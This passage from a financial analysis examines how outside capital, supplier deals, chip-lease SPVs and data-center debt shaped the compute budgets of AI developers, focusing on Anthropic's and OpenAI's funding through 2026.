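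The newcomer still had possible funders. Two of its owners were wealthy real estate developers, and a group of banks had offered it a line of credit. But the owners had planned to rely on the banks and didn't want to risk more of their own money in a business they didn't know. An AI follower with rich backers could be in the same position if those backers stopped funding it after a bad year.

Bolton and colleagues list five conditions for such an attack. The young company must depend on outside money, and that money must depend on its early results. A price cut must be able to damage those results enough to threaten its funding. The rival must know this, and it must have its own cash or much better access to credit. A revenue leader with large earnings could meet the final condition, but the strategy would fail against a follower whose backer didn't care about early results.

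A leader can reduce a follower's funding without intending to. If the leader releases a better model at an ordinary price, the follower may lose customers and then investors. The leader's revenue would then reduce the follower's outside capital as well as add to the leader's own budget. This would not be predatory pricing as Bolton and colleagues define it, because they use the term only for prices that are profitable because they weaken or exclude a rival.

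### Evidence from young technology companies

In Modigliani and Miller's perfect market, a company's spending on research and development (R&D) would depend only on how promising its projects were, not on changes in its cash flow or in investors' appetite for new shares. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, tested this on US high-technology companies. Cash flow and share sales both had significant effects on R&D at young companies, but not at mature ones. The effects at young companies were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s boom in US R&D.

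A companion study, *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (Brown and Petersen, 2007), examined six US manufacturing industries: drugs, computers, communications equipment, electronic components, measuring instruments and medical instruments. Nearly 2,000 companies in these industries first sold shares to the public between 1970 and 2004. For these newcomers, public share sales were the only source of finance with a statistically significant and economically important effect on R&D. Brown and Petersen found no such effect for companies already in these industries before 1970.

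Many of the newcomers caught up. By 2000, newcomers as a group had close to half of the sales and more than half of the R&D in five of the six industries, and some had overtaken the largest established companies. The most successful newcomers had raised an average of more than $1 billion from public shareholders, in 2000 dollars, compared with about $20 million from venture capital funds. Outside capital can help followers overtake leaders that have far higher earnings.

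Outside capital can also disappear. Share prices on the Nasdaq stock exchange, where nearly all of the newcomers were listed, rose sharply in the late 1990s and then collapsed. The newcomers' R&D rose and fell with their share sales, while the established companies' R&D changed little. Promising technology could have raised both share prices and research spending, making finance look more important than it was. But the established companies worked in the same industries, and their spending did not rise and fall in the same way.

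Most of these young technology companies could hardly borrow, because research produces little that a lender can seize and sell. Frontier AI developers, however, spend much of their money on chips and buildings, which can serve as collateral. An AI follower may therefore have more sources of funding when the stock market falls, especially if a cloud company or an SPV owns the equipment.

### A two-developer calculation

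The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of the finance papers. Let *R* be a developer's revenue, *s* the share of revenue it spends on compute, and *X* the outside capital it spends on compute. Its compute spending is

*C = sR + X*

The letters L and F stand for leader and follower. If both have the same *s*, the follower matches the leader's compute spending when

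*X_F = X_L + s(R_L − R_F)*

Suppose the leader has annual revenue of $60 billion and the follower has $30 billion. Both spend half of their revenue on compute, and the leader raises no outside capital. The leader then spends $30 billion a year on compute. The follower can pay for $15 billion itself and needs another $15 billion in outside capital every year to match the leader.

If both revenues triple, to $180 billion and $90 billion, the follower's revenue is still half of the leader's, but the amount it needs from its backers also triples, to $45 billion a year. If the tripling takes two years at a steady rate, the follower needs $15 billion in the first year, $26 billion in the second and $45 billion in the third, or about $86 billion in total. A backer that could easily have closed the gap in the first year may be unable to do so in the third.

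A wider revenue gap also increases the outside capital a follower needs, but only up to the size of the leader's compute budget. If the leader has $60 billion in revenue and a $30 billion compute budget, a follower needs $15 billion with half the leader's revenue and $22.5 billion with a quarter. Growth in the leader's revenue can increase the need without limit.

The follower can also spend a larger share of its revenue on compute. If it spent 80% and the leader 50%, it would need only $6 billion from outsiders in the first year. If salaries and other costs left it 30% for compute, it would need $21 billion.

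These examples assume that the leader raises nothing. Each dollar that it does raise adds a dollar to what the follower needs. How investors divide their money therefore matters as much as how much they have:

| $ billion | Outside capital, leader | Outside capital, follower | Compute spending, leader | Compute spending, follower | Compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside capital | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 2.0 |
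| Follower only | 0 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Equal amounts | 30 | 30 | 60 | 45 | 1.3 |
| In proportion to revenue | 30 | 15 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Strongly favoring the leader | 30 | 5 | 60 | 20 | 3.0 |

When investors give both developers money in proportion to revenue, the ratio of their compute budgets stays equal to the ratio of their revenues. If *X = kR* for both, then *C = (s + k)R*, so this holds whatever the value of *k*. Investors could give the follower enormous sums without helping it catch up. In this case, outside capital doubles both budgets, so the difference between them would grow from $15 billion to $30 billion.

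Equal amounts of outside capital narrow the compute ratio, but the effect shrinks if only revenues grow. With $30 billion each in outside capital and revenues of $180 billion and $90 billion, the leader spends $120 billion on compute and the follower $75 billion, so the ratio rises from 1.3 to 1.6. To keep it at 1.3, outside capital would have to triple along with revenues.

### What it costs to raise the money

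The stake the follower would have to sell to raise its $45 billion depends on what the company is worth. If it is worth $1.25 trillion including the new money, the buyers get 3.6%. If it is worth $300 billion, they get 15%. After three such sales at the same valuations, the original owners would have about 90% of the larger company but only 61% of the smaller one.

Dilution does not necessarily make existing owners poorer. Before the sale, the smaller company's owners held all of a company worth $255 billion. Afterwards they hold 85% of one worth $300 billion, and that stake is also worth $255 billion. In Modigliani and Miller's market, they would have no reason to object to the sale.

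In practice, the original owners may lose control of the company, and they may have to sell shares for less than they are worth. Suppose both companies are worth 25% more than investors believe. Each would be selling about $56 billion of shares for $45 billion. The original owners of each company would lose about $11 billion, which is 4.4% of the market value of their stake in the smaller company and 0.9% in the larger one. A revenue leader that can pay from its own earnings avoids this loss.

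A loan would leave ownership unchanged, but at an interest rate of 8% it would add $3.6 billion a year to the follower's costs.

A follower's outside capital also depends on its revenue, because revenue affects its valuation. If disappointing sales halved the valuation from $300 billion to $150 billion, raising the same $45 billion would mean selling 30% of the company instead of 15%. The follower might still be able to raise the money, but its owners would be less willing to.

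### Does the money follow revenue?

Some outside capital is independent of revenue, meaning the developer would receive about as much even if its sales were much lower. A parent company with another profitable business might provide this kind of capital, as might a government that wants its own AI industry. Other capital depends on revenue, because investors give more to developers that sell more, or withdraw when sales disappoint. Many deals combine the two. For example, a supplier might make a fixed first payment and promise more when the developer reaches a sales target.

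Outside capital can be relied on to narrow the compute gap only if it doesn't depend on revenue and is large compared with the difference in the developers' own earnings. Capital that depends on revenue preserves the gap if it rises in proportion to revenue, and widens it if it rises faster.

It is often hard to tell whether a developer's outside capital depends on its own revenue. The test is whether its funders would have paid as much if it had sold far less. Money that arrives before a developer has many customers cannot depend on its current revenue, but it may depend on the revenue that investors expect. A good new model can also attract customers and investors at the same time, so funding and revenue may rise together even if neither causes the other. Contract terms, the funder's other reasons for paying, and its behavior after a disappointing year are better evidence than the size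 of the deal.

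## Anthropic: financed by cloud companies and lenders before its revenue grew

Anthropic's revenue trailed OpenAI's until the spring of 2026. Dina, citing Reuters, reports that it rose twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, which implies about $0.4 billion in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February 2026. By May, Anthropic's was above $47 billion.

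The table lists Anthropic's main funding up to October 2026. The amounts for 2023 to 2025 and for the February 2026 round come from company announcements and press reports of the time.

| Date | Outside capital | Valuation ($ billion) | Revenue at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Amazon, $8 billion; Google, about $3 billion | – | About $0.4 billion in 2024 |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion round | 61.5 | Run rate above $1 billion |
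| September 2025 | $13 billion round | 183 | Run rate above $5 billion |
| November 2025 | Nvidia, up to $10 billion; Microsoft, up to $5 billion | About 350 | Run rate below $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion round | 380 | Run rate about $14 billion |
| April 2026 | Amazon, $5 billion, with up to $20 billion to follow | – | $4.7 billion in the first quarter |
| May 2026 | $65 billion round | 965 | Run rate above $47 billion |
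| September and October 2026 | Broadcom, loans of up to $42 billion; AMD, up to $5 billion of shares | – | $16.8 billion in the third quarter |

Some of these entries overlap. Fortune (2026) reported the size and valuation of the May round, but large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of it, including $5 billion from Amazon. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) relays these figures from Anthropic's announcement.

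Amazon's first $8 billion was about 20 times Anthropic's 2024 revenue, so it cannot have been a reward for sales. Later rounds were much smaller relative to revenue, at about 2.6 times the revenue run rate in September 2025, 2.1 times in February 2026 and 1.4 times in May 2026. Anthropic received by far the most money while it was overtaking OpenAI or after it had done so.

Some of the cloud companies' funding also depends by contract on Anthropic's sales. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic had stayed small, Google could have withheld that money.

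### Cash, credits and stakes

A cloud company can pay for a stake in an AI developer partly in credits, which the developer can spend only on that company's services. By November 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg does not separate credits from cash in these figures.

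Anthropic's cash balance suggests that nearly all of the $95 billion from its February and May 2026 rounds arrived as cash. The company ended 2025 with $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments and had $122 billion after the May round, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Its business produced only about $3.5 billion of that increase, so roughly $98 billion came from outside.

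Much of the cloud companies' cash will return to them. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, about six times what Amazon has invested, and about $121 billion with Google by July 2033, about five times what Google has invested.

Early funding was expensive for Anthropic's other owners. Amazon invested through notes that convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, so $1 billion of notes converted at the lower price became shares worth almost $40 billion.

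After that sale Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic, worth about $161 billion, and Google held 13.4%, worth about $147 billion. Amazon kept some notes unconverted because it can convert them only while its stake is 12% or less. Lichtenberg calculates that converting all of them would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6% and add about $128 billion to its value.

Anthropic kept control while giving up ownership. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes on its cover a single special share that has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and is held by a company Anthropic's founders set up. A follower can therefore raise very large sums without giving up control, at least if investors want the shares enough to accept these terms.

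The notes also explain Anthropic's reported losses. It lost $42 billion in 2025, but about $34 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge for the rising value of financing that could turn into shares. The same kind of charge caused most of the $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026.

### How much compute customers paid for

The prospectus makes it possible to apply the accounting identity to 2024, 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic's auditors checked the 2025 accounts but not those for the first half of 2026. The 2024 figures below are estimates from the reported growth rates, with compute at a third of its 2025 level.

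| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer revenue | 0.4 | 4.6 | 16.3 |
| Other costs | 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Own earnings | −0.5 | −0.7 | 10.5 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.4 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Compute that own earnings covered | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Compute that outside capital covered | 2.4 | 7.3 | 0 |

By this calculation, outsiders paid for all $9.8 billion of Anthropic's compute in 2024 and 2025, and customers paid for all of its compute in the first half of 2026. Over the whole period, outsiders paid for slightly more than half.

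These shares depend on which expenses are paid from revenue first. If all revenue in 2024 and 2025 had gone to compute, with investors paying the salaries, customers would still have covered only about half of the compute bill for those years. The 2026 column excludes stock-based pay, while the earlier columns include it, so own earnings in 2025 may have been slightly above zero.

Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, about $1.40 in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.08 in the second. It also had positive free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, after operating cash flow of $3.93 billion and capital expenditure of $482 million.

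Much of the customers' money now pays for research, as in the loop that You and Bye describe. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the $8.9 billion went to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent under $3 billion on inference and received $16.3 billion in revenue.

The cloud companies also sell Claude through their marketplaces. These sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% in the nine months to September 2026. Their sales of Claude have become almost as important to Anthropic as their investments.

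Anthropic used little of its investors' money to catch up. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used $10 billion. Tully's lower figure for cash, which may leave out some investments, puts the amount used at $19 billion. The $10 billion estimate is close to Anthropic's combined operating losses of $11 billion for 2024 and 2025.

That sum is small partly because Anthropic rents chips and buildings, so the sum doesn't include what their owners spent on them. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed leases worth about $321 billion that had not yet started.

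### The $50 billion plan

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. The sum was more than five times its annual revenue run rate and more than twice the cash it held at the end of that year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, none of it lent to Anthropic itself. Of that debt, $34.5 billion was for chips and about $15.2 billion was for data centers.

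Epoch AI presents this as a good test of whether investors will lend against an AI company's future revenue, because much of the financing came together in early 2026, before revenue jumped. That timing applies less to the chip deal, which makes up about 70% of the debt. Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026), published on June 10, reports that the deal closed the previous week. By then Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $47 billion and it had just raised $65 billion. The lenders may have begun negotiating when Anthropic was much smaller, but when they signed, it was growing very fast and had plenty of cash.

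### The chip lease, step by step

The chips are TPUs, which Google designs and Broadcom helps to develop and supply. The deal covers more than one gigawatt of them and works as follows:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the chips for five years.
2. An SPV called AI XPV Platform borrows against that promise. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders, alongside Blackstone and several global banks.
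3. The SPV buys the racks of chips as they arrive, and the lenders release the money in about 16 stages. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.
4. Anthropic pays rent to the SPV, which uses it to pay interest and repay the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

Releasing the money in stages protects the lenders, because the SPV never owes much more than the value of the equipment it has received. Broadcom's risk rises as the racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays.

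The lenders belong to three groups. After a default, the A1 and A2 lenders get their money back before the B lenders receive anything.

| Group | Amount ($ billion) | Interest rate | Covered by Broadcom's backstop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom's backstop makes up what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed after a sale, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. To see how this works, suppose that Anthropic defaults while the SPV owes the full $34.5 billion:

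| $ billion | Racks sell for 32 | Racks sell for 20 | Racks are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 lenders receive from the sale | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Broadcom pays them | 0 | 10 | 29 |
| B lenders receive from the sale | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenders' total loss | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The A1 and A2 lenders lose money only if the racks sell for less than $1 billion, so they are lending mostly on Broadcom's credit. The B lenders depend on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the chips.

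### What the two interest rates reveal

The difference between 5.75% and 8.5% comes to $660 million a year on the A2 loan. Broadcom's backstop accounts for only part of this, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders and would accept a lower rate for that reason alone. Epoch AI therefore treats the 2.75 percentage points as an upper bound on the backstop's value to lenders.

That bound may not apply to a deal without Broadcom. The B lenders supplied only 13% of the money. To raise the other $30 billion on its own credit, Anthropic would have needed many more lenders willing to take the same risk, and some might have demanded more than 8.5% or refused. The B lenders may also benefit indirectly from Broadcom's involvement, since rent would probably continue if Broadcom took over the lease.

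So the 8.5% rate is good evidence that some investors would lend billions against Anthropic's rent and its chips without a guarantee, but it is a poor guide to what Anthropic would have paid for the whole $34.5 billion without a supplier in the deal.

Broadcom later agreed to lend Anthropic money itself. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the loan, which Anthropic's filing lists as a source of potential conflicts of interest. The loan carries 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed $10 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $15.4 billion.

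Supplier financing had helped Anthropic when it was behind its competitors. It was available in larger amounts by the time Anthropic led in revenue and had more than $100 billion in cash.

### Five data centers with Google behind the rent

The chips also need buildings and electricity. Anthropic gets these through Fluidstack, a British cloud company that will rent space at five sites and supply it to Anthropic. A separate project company at each site borrowed the money for construction.

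| Site | Developer | Power for computing (megawatts) | Debt ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.2 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.7 |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.3 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.3 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 | 5.7 |
| Total | | 1,428 | 15.2 |

This is about $10.6 billion of debt per gigawatt. The chip loans add $34.5 billion per gigawatt, bringing the total to roughly $45 billion. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, so lenders seem to have provided nearly all of the up-front money. The comparison is rough because that estimate is not specific to TPUs and the developers also put in some of their own money.

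At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf has promised to fund completing the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent as TeraWulf delivers each one, under a ten-year lease that it can extend twice by five years. The rent repays the lenders. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. Google received the right to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for its commitment.

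The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 chip loan, although Google is a very strong guarantor. One likely reason is that Google's guarantee takes effect only when each lease begins, so it doesn't protect lenders if construction runs late. The terms also limit how much Google would pay.

Google is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, its cloud provider, the designer of its chips and a guarantor of its data center rent. It also sells a rival model, Gemini. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers may put their own compute needs first. A supplier that is also a competitor can reduce funding that a follower depends on, even though the supplier gains from every chip the follower uses.

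### Commitments of about $800 billion

Both financings depend on Anthropic's promises to pay in future years, which grew much faster than its revenue. In the first half of 2026, its fixed or minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $266 billion, and its commitments under leases that had not yet started rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion. New or amended agreements added about $245 billion after June.

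Published totals for Anthropic's committed spending differ widely because these categories overlap and the company left the total blank in its October prospectus. Tully puts the total at $630 billion, about 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Mowshowitz and Downing put it at about $800 billion.

The yearly cost is easier to compare with revenue. Spread evenly over their terms, the Amazon commitment costs about $11 billion a year, the Google commitment $17 billion and a $31.4 billion agreement with Microsoft $5 billion. The September draft also lists $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related equipment leases (Almazora 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). These leases last five years, so they cost about $32 billion a year.

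Once all four are running, they will cost about $65 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67 billion. To keep compute at 48% of revenue, as in the second quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $135 billion a year. The $65 billion excludes its agreements with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, most of which Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice.

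If growth continues, Anthropic should reach that level soon. Its revenue rose by 147% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second and by 45% from the second to the third. Even at the slower rate, it would double in about six months. If growth stopped, the cash Anthropic held in June would cover the four commitments for nearly two years without any customer revenue, though the company would also have to pay salaries and other costs.

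Anthropic has itself guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center company's contract to buy electricity. Its longest power agreements run for 20 years and will far outlast its chip leases.

### Would this work without a powerful supplier?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the main limit on frontier compute, at least in the near term, and that other AI companies probably won't need to raise the full cost of their data centers themselves either. The conclusion is convincing for Anthropic, because lenders provided close to the full cost of more than a gigawatt of computing power and Anthropic kept its own cash.

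The case for extending this to other developers is weaker, because Broadcom or Google guaranteed about $45 billion of the $50 billion. Only the B lenders' $4.5 billion had no guarantee.

A follower with no such guarantor might pay a higher rate. On a $30 billion loan, an extra 2.75 percentage points comes to $825 million a year in interest, about a tenth of Epoch AI's $8.5 billion estimate for the yearly cost of a gigawatt. A follower with good models could survive that disadvantage. The greater danger is that lenders would refuse to lend at all. The chip deal doesn't show whether anyone would have lent the other $30 billion without Broadcom.

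A developer that trails the leader might also find a supplier to back it. Broadcom and Google backed Anthropic because they gain when developers use more TPUs, and other chipmakers have the same reason to help developers that use their chips. But suppliers also like customers that are growing. After Anthropic had taken the lead, AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of its shares and to supply it with more than $20 billion of compute.

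Suppliers' credit is also limited. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the first of a series that could finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for frontier developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the first deal's prices, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost up to $690 billion, and Broadcom would have to guarantee up to $600 billion to cover the same share of the debt. It has already sought $60 billion of debt to fund its chips. Broadcom could not support the whole series unless lenders accepted much smaller guarantees.

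Epoch AI expects that they will, because each deal that performs well gives lenders a better record to judge by. That record will mostly cover the developers that borrowed first. Broadcom could also lose rent, loans and guarantee payments at once if Anthropic ran into trouble, so it has reason to be careful about taking on a second developer of the same kind.

Anthropic is also the follower that succeeded, so its history is not evidence of how lenders treat a follower whose sales disappoint. The best evidence here that a weak follower can raise money is the early notes Amazon bought from Anthropic, which had hardly any revenue at the time. But those notes paid for a few billion dollars of compute a year, and the leader's budget is now many times larger.

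Even a follower with enough money may have trouble buying compute. Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand for its models regularly exceeds the compute it can get. Epoch AI points out that sites with a large power connection and permits are much scarcer than land, and Anthropic used several developers partly because each already had such a site. The owners of these sites can therefore choose their tenants, and they are likely to prefer one whose rent Google backs.

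## OpenAI: compute spending far above revenue

OpenAI lost the revenue lead in 2026 while its own sales were still growing quickly. As Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported from the company's audited accounts, revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025. OpenAI has told investors to expect about $35 billion for 2026, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*. Anthropic grew faster:

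| Revenue, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.7 | About 0.4 |
| 2025 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 6 | 11.6 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 10 | 16.8 |

*An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analysis for the data company PitchBook, gives OpenAI's first-quarter figure. The second-quarter figure is the $35 billion minus the other quarters, including a forecast of nearly $13 billion for the fourth. Because OpenAI counts only its own share of sales made through cloud companies, Anthropic's lead is somewhat smaller than it looks.

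OpenAI did not cut its compute spending when it fell behind. In May 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). That is about 1.4 times its expected revenue. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $13.5 billion including stock-based pay, compared with $567 million at Anthropic.

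### Funding up to September 2026

The table lists OpenAI's main sources of outside capital. The amounts for the October 2024 and March 2025 rounds come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026), and their conditions come from company announcements and press reports of the time.

| Date | Funder | Promised ($ billion) | Delivered ($ billion) | Main condition | Valuation ($ billion) |
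|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | Microsoft | 13 | 11.9 by June 2026 | Part of it in cloud credits | – |
| October 2024 | Several investors | 6.6 | 6.6 | Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years | 157 |
| March 2025 | SoftBank and co-investors | 40 | About 40 by December 2025 | Half depended on the same change, by the end of 2025 | 300 |
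| September 2025 | Nvidia | Up to 100 | None known | New data centers using Nvidia chips | – |
| October 2025 | AMD | Rights to 160 million AMD shares | See below | Purchases of AMD chips | – |
| March 2026 | Amazon | 50 | Probably 15 | $35 billion waits for a stock market listing or a technological milestone | 852 |
| March 2026 | Nvidia | 30 | Probably most | None published | 852 |
| March 2026 | SoftBank | 30 | Probably most | None published | 852 |
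| March 2026 | Others, including Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX | 12 | Probably most | None published | 852 |

The split of the March 2026 round comes from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the $122 billion "committed capital", which is not the same as cash received.

OpenAI's cash balance gives a rough idea of how much of the March round investors had paid. The company ended 2025 with about $40 billion in cash, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, and had over $100 billion at the end of September 2026. It burned perhaps $25 billion to $31 billion in between. Investors must therefore have put in some $85 billion to $91 billion, unless OpenAI borrowed part of it. The March round comes to $87 billion without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, so investors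 seem to have paid nearly all of that.

*OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so Amazon will probably not pay the rest soon. The condition makes Amazon's largest payment depend on OpenAI succeeding first, so a follower that does badly may never receive it.

OpenAI closed the March round in the last quarter in which its revenue was higher than Anthropic's, and it is spending the money after losing that lead. It has since tried to raise another $20 billion, but that round was still unfinished in December 2026. OpenAI's experience shows that a former leader can keep outspending its rival for a year or two on money it has already raised. It is weaker evidence that investors will put in tens of billions more after a developer has fallen behind.

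### Microsoft as investor and landlord

Microsoft paid for much of OpenAI's early compute, partly with cloud credits. Most of that money soon went back to Microsoft. In 2025, Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion, including $10.6 billion for research and development and $6.0 billion for the cost of serving customers. The total was more than OpenAI's revenue for the year, and more than Microsoft had invested in it since 2019.

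Some of the $17.2 billion was probably not for compute, because Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which would have been about $2.6 billion. In October 2025 the two companies extended this arrangement to 2032, according to Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft*. In return for its $250 billion cloud commitment, OpenAI gained more freedom to use other clouds. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was about $10 billion, roughly as much as OpenAI collected from all its own customers.

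In April 2026 Microsoft accepted a limit of $38 billion on the total revenue share OpenAI would pay through 2030. Rolfes estimates that without the limit OpenAI would have paid $108 billion to $135 billion under its own revenue forecasts, so the limit could save it $70 billion to $97 billion. The savings could pay for as much compute as a very large funding round, without new money from investors. On current forecasts OpenAI would reach the limit in about 2028, but it would save nothing if its sales grew too slowly to reach the limit by 2030.

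### Nvidia's investment and AMD's warrants

In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in return for non-voting shares. OpenAI would build at least 10 gigawatts of data centers with Nvidia chips, and Nvidia would invest in stages as each gigawatt came online. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026.

Spread evenly, that is $10 billion for each gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion, so OpenAI and its partners would still have needed about $28 billion per gigawatt from other sources. Because Nvidia's money depended on deployment, they would have had to secure most of that other funding before Nvidia paid.

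The two companies did not carry out the deal in this form. Instead, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in the March 2026 round. BingX's *OpenAI trims 2030 compute plan to $600B, down from $1.4T* described this as separate from the $100 billion framework, so OpenAI apparently did not have to finish any data centers to receive it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that the full $100 billion was unlikely because OpenAI was preparing to go public.

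In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. All of these shares together would cost OpenAI $1.6 million and make up about 10% of AMD. In exchange, OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, uses an estimate of about $90 billion for these sales in a list of OpenAI's contracts.

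OpenAI earns the warrants in portions. The first comes with the first gigawatt of chips and the rest as purchases grow, provided that AMD's share price also reaches a series of targets. The warrants work like a discount on the chips, and the discount grows with the share price:

| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares ($ billion) | As a share of $90 billion in chip purchases |
|---|---|---|
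| $100 | 16 | 18% |
| $200 | 32 | 36% |
| $400 | 64 | 71% |
| $600 | 96 | 107% |

The last portion requires a share price of $600, according to AMD's announcements at the time. At that price, the shares would be worth more than the chips. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because each would own a smaller part of the company, though they would also have gained from the rise in the share price.

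OpenAI has to buy chips before it receives any shares, so the warrants don't help it pay for the first gigawatt. AMD scheduled that gigawatt for the second half of 2026, so OpenAI could have earned only the first portion of the shares by December. OpenAI still named AMD as one of its chip suppliers in March 2026. AMD has since also agreed to invest in Anthropic.

### The dispute over circular financing

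Critics call deals like these circular. A supplier gives its customer money, the customer spends it on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports higher sales. The higher sales raise the supplier's share price, which makes it easier to fund more customers. *The American Prospect* covered these deals in an October 2025 article titled "The AI Ouroboros", after the mythical snake that eats its own tail. The critics fear that these sales look like demand for AI when the supplier's own money partly paid for them.

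Defenders reply that the suppliers are betting on real demand. On this view, people want to use AI, but OpenAI cannot yet pay for all the chips it needs to serve them, so the suppliers take shares in place of some of the cash. OpenAI's March 2026 announcement relies on the same loop from compute to revenue that You and Bye describe. If the loop works, the suppliers get both the sales and a valuable stake in OpenAI.

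A simplified example shows why a supplier might accept the risk. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that then buys $30 billion of its chips, which cost Nvidia $9 billion to make. Nvidia pays out $19 billion and takes in $30 billion, so it gains $11 billion even if its shares in the developer become worthless. It would have gained $21 billion by selling the same chips to a customer that needed no investment. Supporting a weaker developer therefore makes most sense when the supplier would otherwise have unsold chips, because when chips are scarce it can sell them to someone else and keep the $10 billion.

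The developer still has to find the other $20 billion, so circular money alone cannot keep it going. In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI expected to receive about $48 billion from customers and roughly $127 billion from investors. Amazon's and Nvidia's contributions to the March round make up about $45 billion, or a quarter, of that combined total, excluding Amazon's conditional payment. Most of the remaining investment came from SoftBank and its co-investors. SoftBank is also a partner in some of OpenAI's data centers, so the line between suppliers and other investors is not perfectly clear.

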